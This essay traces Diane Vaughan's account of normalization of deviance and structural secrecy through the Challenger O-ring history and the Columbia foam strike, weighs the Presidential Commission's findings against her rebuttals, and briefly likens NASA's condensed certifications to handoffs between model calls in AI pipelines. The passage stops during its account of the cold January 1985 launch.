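# Normalization of deviance and structural secrecy in the Challenger and Columbia disasters, and their possible counterparts in AI pipelines

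## The two accidents and how NASA cleared flights

Normalization of deviance is the gradual process by which a group comes to treat a departure from what it expected as acceptable, until its members no longer see it as a departure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea while studying how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 even though booster seals had been damaged on earlier flights. She also described structural secrecy, in which division of labour, hierarchy and condensed reporting can keep people from understanding how serious a problem is, even though nobody hides it. The loss of another shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 provided a second case for testing her account. Vaughan wrote about people, but AI systems that chain together many runs of a model also pass work through many stages, each of which gets only part of the information, so some of her mechanisms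 might arise there too.

### Challenger

At launch, a shuttle's crew rode in the orbiter, a winged craft whose engines burned liquid hydrogen and oxygen from a large External Tank. Two Solid Rocket Boosters attached to the tank supplied extra thrust. Challenger lifted off from the Kennedy Space Center in Florida at about 11:38 a.m. on 28 January 1986 and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board, including a schoolteacher. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint near the bottom of the right-hand booster.

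Each booster's motor consisted of four steel segments packed with propellant, which workers stacked at the launch site. The bottom rim of one segment (the tang) slid into a U-shaped slot (the clevis) on top of the segment below. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the booster and sealed the gap between tang and clevis. The primary ring was meant to seal the joint, with the secondary ring as a backup. Heat-resistant putty filled the space on the propellant side to keep burning gas off the rubber.

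The seal depended on timing. At ignition the gas pressed on the putty, which squeezed the air in front of it, and the air pushed the primary ring into the gap and closed it. The same pressure also began to bend the metal, moving the tang and clevis apart. This movement was essentially complete after 600 milliseconds, when the gap at the primary ring had widened by as much as 0.029 inches. A ring that had not seated early might never seat. Engineers used "blow-by" for hot gas getting past a ring and "erosion" for the gas eating into the rubber.

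Cold, a narrow gap in the joint and the putty all worked against the seal that morning. The air temperature was 36°F (2°C), 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch, and the Presidential Commission put the coldest part of the failed joint at about 28°F. Cold rubber springs back slowly, and a squeezed O-ring at 75°F recovers its shape five times as readily as one at 30°F. The segments had also grown slightly through earlier use, which left an average gap of only 0.004 inches. With so little space, the ring filled its groove completely and left no room for gas to get behind it and push. The putty could also delay the gas pressure by half a second or more.

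Investigators tested these conditions on scaled-down rigs. With a starting gap of 0.004 inches, the ring failed to seal at 25°F and did not seal cleanly every time until the temperature reached 55°F. With a gap of 0.020 inches, it sealed in most tests even at 25°F. The investigators acknowledged that the rigs did not fully reproduce a real joint, but the results show that cold alone does not fully explain the failure. The Commission concluded that the design was "unacceptably sensitive to a number of factors", including temperature.

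Cameras caught the first sign of failure 0.678 seconds after ignition, when puffs of dark smoke came from the joint at about three a second, roughly the rate at which the boosters were flexing. No further sign was visible until a flame appeared at about 58 seconds. The Commission could not tell whether a small leak had continued all along or debris from the burning propellant had plugged the hole until steering movements and high winds shook it loose. The escaping flame reached the External Tank. According to the investigators' account in the Los Angeles Times (1986), the hydrogen tank began to fail just after 73 seconds and the released hydrogen burned almost explosively. The orbiter, at 46,000 feet and nearly twice the speed of sound, broke up under the force of the air.

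### Columbia

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. As on every shuttle, foam insulation covered the outside of its External Tank to keep heat out of the propellants and limit ice build-up. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that a piece of foam came off during the launch and struck the left wing. The crew spent more than two weeks in orbit, while managers judged that the strike did not endanger the flight.

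Damage of that kind endangered an orbiter during re-entry, when it hit the atmosphere at more than 17,000 miles an hour and relied on a heat shield over its wings and body to survive. On 1 February the wing damage caused Columbia to break apart during re-entry, and its seven crew members died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) bases its finding about the physical cause on five separate lines of evidence (aerodynamics, heating, sensor readings, recovered debris and images), which all led to the same conclusion. The board also held that the accident was not a random event and was rooted in the shuttle program's history and management.

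A seal on Challenger failed within a second of ignition, and the shuttle was destroyed little more than a minute later. Columbia was destroyed sixteen days after it was damaged. In both accidents, the part that failed belonged to a system that NASA had formally certified as ready to fly.

### Who did what

NASA ran the shuttle through several field centres and many private contractors, in four levels of management. The posts at the time of Challenger's last flight, as the Presidential Commission set them out, were these:

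| Level | Responsibility | Holder in January 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Associate Administrator for Space Flight, NASA Headquarters | Jesse Moore |
| II | Shuttle program manager, Johnson Space Center | Arnold Aldrich |
| III | Managers of individual projects at Johnson, Marshall and Kennedy | Lawrence Mulloy, for the boosters, at Marshall |
| IV | Contractors | Joseph Kilminster, for Morton Thiokol's booster programs |

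Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, managed the boosters. They were Marshall's first solid-fuel motor program and used the largest solid motors yet built in the United States. Marshall's director, William Lucas, was not in the chain shown in the table, but the center's project managers briefed him before each flight. Kennedy assembled and launched the shuttle.

Morton Thiokol designed and built the boosters at its plant in Utah, under a contract it won in November 1973, which NASA valued at about $800 million. NASA's selection board had rated Thiokol last of four bidders on design and first on management. The Commission found from the report of the officials who chose Thiokol that they considered the technical criticisms easy to correct and gave most weight to cost, on which Thiokol bid lower than the other three.

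NASA also had staff who checked the work of others. Safety staff dealt with hazards, reliability staff with whether parts would work as planned and how bad a failure would be, and quality assurance staff with whether hardware met its specification. The Chief Engineer at Headquarters was responsible for all three areas and had a staff of 20, one of whom spent a quarter of his time on this work for the shuttle and another a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of the hardware. At Kennedy, most of these offices reported to the supervisors who prepared the shuttle for launch. Johnson had plenty of safety engineers, but the Commission noted that it had too little expertise on Marshall's hardware.

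### The Flight Readiness Review

Before every launch, each level certified to the one above it that its part of the shuttle was ready. The process started at Level IV, where each contractor certified its hardware in writing. The Level III project managers at Johnson and Marshall received these statements and held their own reviews. Marshall's managers then also presented to their centre director, and Kennedy's director chaired a separate review of the launch facilities. At Level II, the managers of each part of the shuttle assured Aldrich's office that they had finished its manufacture, assembly, testing and checkout. The Level I review came last, about two weeks before launch. Moore chaired it, and the Chief Engineer, the program manager, the centre directors, the project managers and senior contractor staff attended.

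A Mission Management Team took charge 48 hours before launch and kept responsibility until the crew had left the orbiter after landing. It met a day before launch to close any remaining items, review new or continuing anomalies, and hear the weather forecast. Senior officials asked everyone to report new concerns at any time until lift-off.

Challenger's flight reviews followed the schedule set by NASA's directives. Kilminster signed Thiokol's certification on 9 January, and the Level I review was on 15 January. The Mission Management Team met on 25 January. On 27 January it called off that day's launch because of crosswinds and set the next attempt for the following morning. That night, in a telephone conference with Marshall, Thiokol's managers overrode their engineers' advice against launching in the cold.

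### Anomalies, criticality, constraints and waivers

An anomaly is hardware behaviour that the design did not predict. The Commission defined an in-flight anomaly as an unexpected event or an unexplained departure from past experience. Project staff were supposed to log and explain each one, then submit it to Level II for formal closure with a signed form and a drawing or graph of the problem.

Engineers gave every component a criticality rating based on the consequences of its failure under the worst conditions. Failure of a Criticality 1 part would mean the loss of the vehicle or crew, and failure of a Criticality 2 part would mean the loss of the mission. Everything else was Criticality 3. An added R, for redundant, meant that the part had a backup and that the loss would follow only if both failed. The booster joint was first rated 1R, in November 1980, because it had two O-rings. In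 December 1982 Marshall changed the rating to Criticality 1 because it had accepted that the joint could bend enough to leave the second ring unable to seal once the motor reached about 40 percent of its maximum pressure.

A waiver was formal permission to fly without meeting a stated requirement. NASA required most shuttle systems to be fail-safe, meaning they could have one failure and still end the mission successfully. A Criticality 1 part did not meet that standard, so it needed a waiver, and its entry on the Critical Items List had to include a written argument for keeping it. Levels II and I approved the waiver for the joint in March 1983, a week before the sixth shuttle flight. NASA called a hazard an "acceptable risk" once engineers had analysed and cleared it in this way.

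Under a rule that Marshall issued in 1980, an unresolved problem with any part ranked 1, 1R, 2 or 2R was a launch constraint until engineers had fixed it or had good enough grounds to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Project offices had to inform Level II of constraints. Mulloy could waive a constraint on the boosters himself, one flight at a time. In July 1985 he imposed one because gas had damaged a secondary ring in the booster's nozzle joint, and he then waived it for every flight that followed.

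The term "launch constraint" meant something different inside NASA than outside it. The Commission took a constraint to arise from a problem serious enough to justify not launching. Mulloy testified that it required his project to bring the latest data to the Flight Readiness Review and show whether the damage was still within the "experience base", the range of conditions and damage that shuttles had already come through safely. To an outsider, waiving a constraint sounds like ignoring a ban, but Mulloy was describing a question he had to answer before each flight. Neither reading establishes whether his answers were good.

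### Vaughan's question

Vaughan noticed the same gap. She told Columbia Magazine that, on reading an exchange between a member of the Commission and a NASA manager, she realised that the Commission had not understood the manager's language. She had come to the case expecting an example of wrongdoing. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts that she was comparing corporate crime, police misconduct and domestic violence for a book on wrongdoing in organisations, and wanted one more example, from an organisation not run for profit. Challenger looked ideal, and she planned a chapter on it. The research grew into *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a book of some 500 pages.

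Diane Vaughan began by asking why NASA's managers broke their own rules on the eve of the Challenger launch. She ended up reconstructing every decision about the boosters from 1977 to 1985 and asking what each one had meant to the people who made it. She wanted to understand how engineers and managers who knew about the damage had come to see another flight as reasonable. She calls her method historical ethnography, the attempt to recover a group's culture and structure from the documents it left behind.

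Vaughan used more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents at the National Archives, the Commission's volumes (including 2,500 pages of testimony), and a separate investigation by a House committee. She obtained the engineers' risk assessments for all shuttle launches under the Freedom of Information Act. She also read about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 percent of the people interviewed had never testified in public. She conducted her own interviews with NASA and contractor staff, a member of the Commission and three of its investigators, and spoke to many of them so often that she gives no total number of interviews.

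The engineering papers were written before the accident, by people who didn't know it would happen. The testimony and interviews came afterward, when every witness knew the outcome and had reason to remember earlier decisions as sensible or earlier doubts as strong. Vaughan acknowledges that the available records were "certainly not all the evidence".

The question can also be asked about other kinds of organisation because her method compares similar processes in different settings, reasoning that organisations share features such as hierarchy and division of labour. She insists on explaining each case by itself first, so that the differences show.

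A pipeline is an AI system in which the output of some model calls becomes the input of others. A model call is one run of an AI model, which keeps nothing afterward unless the system stores it. Suppose a software company checks each new release in three steps. One call summarizes raw test logs, another merges several summaries into a report, and a third uses the report to recommend release or delay. The third call has access only to the report and its own instructions, so if a summary left out a warning, the report may give no sign that anything is missing. The third call also can't compare this release with the last ten unless the system supplies stored state, which is whatever the pipeline keeps between runs, such as memory files, past decisions or updated model weights. Each handoff of information between calls plays roughly the role that a signed certification played at NASA. The comparison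 is limited, because a model call has no career to protect and, without stored state, no memory of earlier runs. Still, Vaughan wanted to know how a series of steps that each looked proper to the people taking them could end in a launch that should not have happened, and the same question applies to any system that divides up its work and passes on condensed results.

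## The charge that managers knowingly took the risk, and Vaughan's reply

Most of the press concluded from the official investigation in 1986 that NASA's managers knew the booster joints were dangerous and launched anyway to keep to the schedule. Vaughan calls this explanation "amoral calculation". She started from it herself, and worked on the case for more than a year before giving it up for a more complex one.

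### The case against the managers

*The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, a chapter of the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, called the decision to launch "flawed" and put much of the blame on what senior officials had not heard. When Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich reviewed the flight, they did not know about Lawrence Mulloy's launch constraint on the boosters, his waiving of it for six flights in a row, or the Thiokol engineers' objections the night before launch. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched with all the facts. It was troubled that Marshall's managers seemed to have a habit of settling serious problems internally, and it concluded that Thiokol's managers had gone against their own engineers, at Marshall's urging, "in order to accommodate a major customer".

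There was other evidence of pressure. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the launch, testified that he felt management was under a lot of pressure to launch. *An Accident Rooted in History*, another chapter of the Presidential Commission's report, examines the joint's March 1983 waiver. Aldrich and another program official, Richard Kohrs, told investigators that NASA approved the waiver so that the sixth flight could go ahead. Michael Weeks, who signed it at Headquarters, denied any connection between the waiver and the flight.

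In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close the records of problems that had been open for six months or more, including O-ring damage. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote the memorandum asking for closure while a task force he belonged to was still looking for a fix. When the Commission's chairman, William Rogers, asked why he would close the problem then, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, an entry in Marshall's tracking system marked the problem closed. Mulloy and a colleague testified that they had rejected the request and that the staff who ran the system had marked the problem closed by mistake.

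Engineers had also put their worries in writing for years. The Commission collected their memos and concluded that NASA and Thiokol had failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. In August 1985 managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA Headquarters in Washington on every earlier case of O-ring erosion. The Commission found that the briefing was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight.

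The harshest critic, the physicist and Commission member Richard Feynman, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette. He said that when a shuttle flew with O-ring erosion and nothing happened, people supposed that the risk was lower for the next flight and relaxed their standards a little. The Commission quoted him in its findings and wrote that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time".

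Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the report, also compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight and management at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at management's rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Challenger was lost on the program's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was about 22 percent by the engineers' estimate and about 1 in 4,000 by management's. One accident can't establish the true rate, but it is strong evidence against management's estimate.

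Feynman went further outside the report. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA*, he accused the agency of either intentionally misleading Congress and the public or lacking common sense. According to Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*, Rogers tried to persuade Feynman to tone down his critique, and Feynman threatened to resign if the Commission left it out.

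### What the charge requires

These accusations don't all describe the same offence. Officials who had not heard about the constraint or the engineers' objections could not have knowingly taken the risk, so that charge applies mainly to the managers at Marshall and Thiokol. The Commission conceded that neither group appeared to believe the O-ring damage posed a critical risk. It also wrote that Marshall's project managers thought they had ample margin as long as the joints passed a leak check, in which workers pumped air between the two rings at 200 pounds per square inch.

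Feynman's comparison has a similar problem. Someone who plays Russian roulette knows that the gun is loaded, but the people he describes sincerely, though wrongly, inferred that the danger had shrunk. This is close to what Vaughan later called normalization of deviance. Feynman also left open two explanations for the gap between the estimates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. Managers may have believed their own figure, in which case they were badly wrong about the shuttle but weren't knowingly risking lives by relying on it. Or they may have offered a figure they didn't believe to keep Congress happy, which would be deception.

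The charge therefore depended heavily on the rule violations. A manager who breaks a safety rule to launch on time presumably does so knowingly, and the Commission's report seemed to contain a series of such cases. These cases had drawn Vaughan to the subject. In a 1983 book she had argued that competition and scarce resources push organisations to break rules, that their structure gives them the opportunity, and that regulators regularly fail to deter them.

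Vaughan treated rule-breaking as essential to misconduct, so she tested the case by checking the three most controversial alleged violations against NASA's written procedures. In the thirteenth month of her project, she concluded that all three actions had complied with the rules, and she threw out her hypothesis. She then suspected that the other alleged violations might also look different from inside the agency.

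### The waivers

At the National Archives, Vaughan watched video of the Commission's hearings and saw members grow angry with Mulloy over the launch constraint. They kept asking why he would "waive" it, and she took them to mean "ignore". She found that a waiver at NASA was a signed record that followed an extra engineering review, so a manager who waived a constraint had followed the procedure.

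This is a good answer to the accusation that Mulloy simply brushed the constraint aside, and it fits his own testimony. It is a weaker answer to the Commission's other findings. NASA's rules for reporting problems required Marshall to take launch constraints to Level II, and Marshall had not done so. The Commission found no mention of this constraint or its waivers in the briefing papers for any Flight Readiness Review. Challenger flew without any record of a waiver because the mistaken entry of 23 January had taken the problem off the list. Vaughan's statement that no rules were violated therefore looks too strong with regard to the reporting of the constraint.

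Mulloy's test, staying within the experience base, was also looser than Marshall's 1980 rule, which required grounds to conclude that an unfixed problem would not occur on the next flight. The Commission's table shows erosion of a nozzle O-ring on four of the six flights he cleared.

The constraint was prompted by a primary ring in a nozzle joint that apparently never sealed at all. Marshall blamed a leak check done at too low a pressure, at which the putty could hide a bad ring, and raised the pressure for later flights. Mulloy therefore had reasonable grounds for thinking he had dealt with "the problem" if that meant a defective ring passing the check, but he plainly hadn't if it meant hot gas eroding the rings.

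Not everyone on the inside shared his understanding. Russell testified that he understood a constraint to mean that a launch could not proceed until everyone agreed the problem was under control, and that he had not realised there was a formal constraint in this case. Vaughan worked out what the word meant to the people at Marshall who used it, but did not show that it meant the same thing to the contractor whose engineers had to explain the damage.

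### The words on the charts

Feynman was astonished to find "acceptable risk" and "acceptable erosion" on the engineering charts for the boosters. The phrases seemed to be written proof that NASA had decided to accept damage to a vital seal. Vaughan noticed that the Commission had looked only at the booster charts. She found the same language throughout the program, in charts for other parts of the shuttle.

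NASA's "The Acceptable Risk Process", written in 1981 before the first shuttle flight, explained why. It acknowledged that the shuttle was experimental and that some risk would remain in each part after engineers had done everything they could. The phrase on a chart therefore meant that someone had followed the safety procedure.

This is the clearest of Vaughan's corrections. NASA put the same words on the charts for every component, so they can't show that it was reckless about one of them. They also can't show that the booster engineers had done their analysis well, and the Commission's more serious complaint was about the analysis. One commissioner suggested to Mulloy that the limits for flying had gone up as the damage got worse. Mulloy agreed that they had in the case where the primary ring failed to seal. Vaughan's finding explains the vocabulary but not how those limits changed from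 flight to flight.

### Leon Ray's memo

In September 1977, engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. They expected the joint to close under the load, but it opened. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote up the problem that October. According to Vaughan, the Commission's report gave the impression that he had called the design "unacceptable", but when she found the document in the archive, she saw that he had called "no change" unacceptable. He went on to list ways to make the joint acceptable, and later joined a team that carried them out.

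Vaughan is right about the memo, though the Presidential Commission was less careless than she makes it sound. It began its chapter by saying that NASA had rejected its engineers' judgment that the design was unacceptable, but a few pages later it quoted Ray's phrase correctly. It also had two stronger memos that Ray wrote and his superior John Miller signed. The first, in January 1978, described proper sealing with shims (thin strips of metal that tighten the joint) as "mandatory" to prevent catastrophic failure. The second, a year later, called Thiokol's position on the adequacy of the design "completely unacceptable". The Commission found no reply to either.

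Later events partly support each side. By September 1980 NASA could report larger O-rings and thicker shims, which supports Vaughan's picture of an engineer whose objections led to changes. However, Ray's preferred long-term fix was to redesign the tang, and the Commission found that management never recommended redesigning the joint before the accident. In 1984 Ray was still disputing Thiokol's figures for how far the joint opened. Vaughan reports that he nonetheless agreed, before the eve of the launch, that the boosters were an acceptable risk, though he may still have thought that his employer had settled for an inferior fix.

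### Boisjoly's memo

On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, warning that failure of a joint between booster segments would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Vaughan argues that readers at NASA would not have heard this as the plain alarm it seems to outsiders. "Catastrophe" was an official category in the system that ranked each of the shuttle's 60,000 parts by the consequences of its failure, and more than 700 parts shared the boosters' rank. Boisjoly was naming the known consequence of losing a part in that class. When people at NASA were really worried, they told each other so with euphemisms such as "a bad day".

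Vaughan's reply deals with only one word of the memo. Boisjoly also called it a mistake to have flown "without fear of failure". He wrote that if the damage just seen in a nozzle joint happened in a joint between segments, whether the joint held would be "a jump ball", the toss that starts a basketball game. The phrase is a statement about probability, which the official categories left out. He wrote too of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. These phrases are clear without knowledge of NASA's vocabulary, and Lund, who worked at Thiokol, was not reading the memo as a NASA bureaucrat.

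Boisjoly, though, asked Lund for a team to solve the problem and did not ask him to stop the flights. On 20 August Lund announced a task force, noting that a leak at any of the joints would be catastrophic. Boisjoly later testified that tests of how the rings behaved in the first fraction of a second had given him his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly under normal circumstances. This testimony strongly supports Vaughan's claim that he too had accepted the risk before the last night, especially since he had more reason than any other witness to say otherwise.

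### How the Commission chose its evidence

The documents were available to everyone, but the Commission read them very differently from Vaughan. She attributes this to the limited time the members had and the fact that they already knew the outcome. The hearing videos convinced her that they were trying hard to find out what had happened.

President Reagan gave the Commission three months. To save time, it brought in government investigators, who conducted the 160 interviews, with transcripts averaging 40 to 60 pages each, and then briefed the members on which topics to pursue and which witnesses to call. Information got shorter at each step and lost its context. The members searched the documents by computer using key words and names, so a memo such as Ray's from 1977 could turn up without the decisions that came before and after it.

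The investigators already knew that the decision to launch had been disastrous, so they looked for witnesses who could explain what was wrong with it. Fifteen working engineers had taken part in the teleconference the night before the launch, and the Commission called the seven who opposed launching but none of those who favoured it. Vaughan thinks this produced a story of good engineers and bad managers, which testimony from the full group would have complicated.

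The sample was skewed, but less than this might suggest, because the Commission also questioned Mulloy and other managers who had supported the launch, and printed long stretches of their testimony. Vaughan's evidence is skewed too. She interviewed the five key NASA managers in 1992, six years after the accident, when they had good reason to welcome a sociologist who didn't see them as villains. She later sent the manuscript to her interviewees, and reports that only Boisjoly objected to the interpretation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." The interviewees' approval is some check on the facts but much weaker evidence of the managers' innocence, which has to be judged mainly from documents written before the accident.

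### Whether following the rules settles it

The sociologist Peter Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, found the book mostly persuasive. He accepted that people at NASA had followed procedure, that belief in the safety of the O-rings was pervasive, and that the accusations of rule-breaking rested on a misunderstanding. But he objected that Vaughan's argument that there was no wrongdoing too often came down to insisting that people had followed the rules, which "tends to assume what needs to be proven".

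Under the test Vaughan set herself in the first year, misconduct required a broken rule, so proving that nobody had broken one was enough to show that there was no misconduct. But a manager can also use a procedure as cover, signing each form correctly while privately expecting trouble. Vaughan allows that normalization of deviance could contribute to misconduct in other organisations, and Meiksins asked why it could not have done so in this case. He conceded that there was no clear evidence that anyone had used the rules this way, but argued that her method could not have ruled it out.

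He thought the gap was widest at Thiokol, where she seemed to have had relatively limited access. Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch even though they lacked hard data, which was extremely unusual for a contractor, and their managers then left them out of the final decision. He suggested that people at the company may have been more worried before that night than they had let on to NASA, and that they may have kept quiet until NASA asked because NASA was their customer.

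Testimony the Commission gathered gives this some support. Robert Ebeling, who managed the ignition system at Thiokol, began an October 1985 report with the word "HELP!" and complained that the O-ring task force was being delayed by every possible means. He came to think that the company should not ship another motor until it had fixed the joint, and he told other members of the task force so. Asked whether he had voiced the concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." Concern inside Thiokol was therefore greater than the official reviews reflected. His answer also makes it less likely that managers heard his most serious warning and ignored it.

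The charge of a knowing gamble is poorly supported. Nobody has produced a memo or a witness showing that a manager expected the joint to fail and launched regardless. The motive is also weak, since a disaster would harm NASA far more than a delay, and NASA often delayed launches. Vaughan points out that it had put off Challenger's last flight three times and the flight before it seven times, and that the booster engineers who opposed the launch had earlier caused a two-month delay. The Commission's milder charges are much better supported. It found that Marshall failed to report the constraint upward as the rules required, that its managers cleared flights on a loose standard, and that Thiokol was under pressure to please a customer.

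Vaughan offers a choice between mistake and misconduct, but some of the record fits neither very well. People can sincerely believe that a risk is acceptable and still have been careless in reaching that belief. Feynman's second possibility, that NASA lacked common sense, would be carelessness of this kind. Judging how careless the engineers and managers were requires knowing what evidence they had before each launch and how they reasoned from it.

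## Vaughan on how O-ring damage came to be accepted

Thiokol and NASA expected the putty in the booster joints to keep all hot gas away from the O-rings. By mid-January 1986, gas had eroded at least one ring on 12 of the shuttle's 24 flights, and Marshall was telling NASA Headquarters that the latest flights had shown no anomalies. Thiokol and NASA had not given up the original expectation in any single decision. Vaughan traces the change to a routine that engineers and managers repeated, following NASA's procedures each time. She calls the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

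### A decision repeated from launch to launch

The routine had five steps. It started with a signal of potential danger, usually damage that engineers found when they took apart a recovered booster. NASA or Thiokol then officially acknowledged the danger, for example by filing a problem report. Engineers reviewed the evidence, managers formally accepted the risk for the next flight, and the shuttle flew. If it came back safely, the reasoning that had cleared the flight became a precedent, and the next review started from that precedent instead of the original design.

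The tenth flight, in February 1984, led to all five steps. Engineers found erosion in two joints. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall began tracking the problem. Thiokol then calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and cited a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed at about three times the pressure inside a firing motor. In late March the top-level Flight Readiness Review agreed to fly again, accepting that some erosion might occur. The eleventh flight took off on 6 April and came back with a ring eroded by 0.034 inches, well below the calculated maximum.

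A reviewer looking only at that flight would have seen a correct prediction. Vaughan emphasizes that the question had changed. Before February 1984, an eroded ring meant that the joint had not worked as designed. Afterwards, the question was only whether the erosion was deeper than 0.090 inches.

Vaughan calls the cumulative effect of such decisions the production of culture. The people working on the boosters built up a shared belief that the risk was acceptable by repeatedly acting on that belief. Her best evidence that they shared it is that the engineers who opposed launching Challenger had themselves drawn up the charts and risk assessments that cleared the earlier flights.

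The correspondence from 1984 also records a disagreement between two organisations, Marshall and Thiokol, which fits badly with a story of cautious engineers and reckless managers. In June, Marshall told Thiokol that the erosion worried NASA and that the design had to change, possibly including the putty. Thiokol's engineers discussed this and could not agree that a change was mandatory. In July a Marshall engineer, Ben Powers, told Thiokol that Marshall would not accept its opinion that no further tests were necessary. Both organisations continued with shuttle flights despite the disagreement.

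Some engineers objected to particular steps. Keith Coates, an engineer at Marshall, complained in February 1984 that Thiokol had not dealt with how well a ring would seal after losing 0.065 inches. George Morefield, chief engineer of the contractor United Space Boosters, compared the joint with the one on the Air Force's Titan rocket, which had flown more than a thousand such joints without a failure. He thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail and recommended a panel to study the putty. The top-level review responded by ordering Mulloy to review the seals. But it classed the order as outside the flight review, so Marshall did not have to complete the work before the next launch. Thiokol gave its final answer in August 1985, after eight more shuttle flights.

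### The damage, flight by flight

The joints between booster segments were called field joints because workers assembled them at the launch site. One of these failed on Challenger. The nozzle joint, at the bottom of the booster, had its own pair of O-rings. The table lists every flight before Challenger with known damage to the rings in either kind of joint. The temperatures come from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, and the damage data come from the commission's *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*. Depths are in inches and refer to the primary ring unless the table says otherwise. Nine other flights came back with undamaged rings, and the boosters from the fourth shuttle flight sank at sea.

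| Flight | Launch date | Joint temperature | Damage | Treatment in later flight reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 Nov 1981 | 70°F | Field joint, 0.053 | Not discussed |
| 6 | 4 Apr 1983 | 67°F | Nozzle joints, heat marks only | Not discussed |
| 10 | 3 Feb 1984 | 57°F | Field joint, 0.040; nozzle joint, 0.039 | "Acceptable", given a calculated maximum of 0.090 |
| 11 | 6 Apr 1984 | 63°F | Nozzle joint, 0.034 | Discussed at an early review, not at Level I |
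| 12 | 30 Aug 1984 | 70°F | Nozzle joint, 0.046, with soot past the ring; field joint, 0.028 | "Allowable" |
| 15 | 24 Jan 1985 | 53°F | Field joint, 0.038; gas past primary rings in four joints; a secondary ring heated | "Acceptable risk", given brief exposure and a backup ring |
| 16 | 12 Apr 1985 | 67°F | Nozzle joint, 0.068 | No mention found |
| 17 | 29 Apr 1985 | 75°F | Nozzle joint, 0.171, and 0.032 on the secondary ring | "Closed" after a change to the leak check |
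| 18 | 17 Jun 1985 | 70°F | Nozzle joints, 0.023, with gas past the rings | No mention found |
| 19 | 29 Jul 1985 | 81°F | Nozzle joint, heat mark only | Reported as undamaged |
| 20 | 27 Aug 1985 | 76°F | Nozzle joint, 0.064 | "Within experience base" |
| 22 | 30 Oct 1985 | 75°F | Nozzle joint, 0.075; gas past rings in two field joints | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 23 | 26 Nov 1985 | 76°F | Nozzle joints, 0.039, with gas past one ring | No anomalies reported at Level I |
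| 24 | 12 Jan 1986 | 58°F | Nozzle joint, 0.011; field joint, 0.004; gas past one ring | No anomalies reported at Level I |

The last column shows the normalization most clearly. "Acceptable risk" was standard wording on NASA charts for every part of the shuttle, so the phrase proves little by itself. But the way managers described the same kind of damage changed within two years. In March 1984 they presented erosion as a technical issue and gave a calculation to justify flying with it. By September 1985, one line saying the erosion was within experience was enough. In December they reported no anomalies at Level I after a flight in which rings in both nozzle joints had eroded.

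The last flight before Challenger launched on 12 January. Marshall held its final review for Challenger the next day, before engineers could inspect the boosters from that flight. At the Level I review on 15 January, Mulloy reported no anomalies from that flight and no major problems.

### How the first acceptance became a number

The first erosion, in November 1981, does not fit Vaughan's sequence neatly, because engineers studied the damage but did not formally accept it at any flight review. Gas removed 0.053 inches of the O-ring, about a fifth of its thickness, and no field joint suffered deeper erosion until Challenger. Yet nobody raised it at the reviews for the third flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system as it did other anomalies. Thiokol suspected that holes in the putty were the cause and began testing how workers applied it.

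Vaughan told Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, "The first time it happened, they accepted it." In her article she writes that the first decision to accept the risk established a numerical engineering standard, which became a precedent after a successful flight. In the flight reviews, however, the 0.090-inch standard first appears in March 1984, 28 months and eight launches after the first erosion. The same round of reviews was also the first to mention the damage from the second and sixth flights. The standard therefore covered the 1981 damage retroactively. For more than two years, NASA had flown with a known departure from the design without giving any reason in its flight reviews for thinking it safe. This counts more heavily against NASA than a careful analysis that turned out to be wrong.

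The limit was based on engineers' belief that a hole in the putty could focus hot gas into a jet, which would strike a small part of the primary ring. If the ring had already sealed the joint, the jet would last only until the gas filled the small space between putty and ring. Thiokol put the worst-case damage from this short exposure at 0.090 inches, but the calculation assumed that the ring had sealed, which engineers needed to be sure of.

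The margin was also very thin. When Commission members asked Mulloy how he could call it wide, he said that tests had shown a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, about two and a half times the worst erosion seen in a field joint, 0.053 inches. Alton Keel, a member of the Commission's staff, pointed out that the earlier flight reviews had relied on a predicted worst case of 0.090 and a demonstrated tolerance of 0.095, a margin of between 5 and 6 percent. Mulloy agreed, and explained that the higher tolerance came from later tests with hot gas.

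His factor of two and a half compared the damage a ring could survive with the worst damage so far. Keel's margin instead used the worst damage the engineers expected, so it alone allowed for the next flight being worse than any before it.

### The cold launch of January 1985

The fifteenth flight took off with its O-rings at 53°F, colder than on any earlier flight. Gas got past the primary ring in four joints. In one field joint it heated the secondary ring, which had never happened before, and blackened the grease behind the primary ring over 110 degrees of the booster's circumference.

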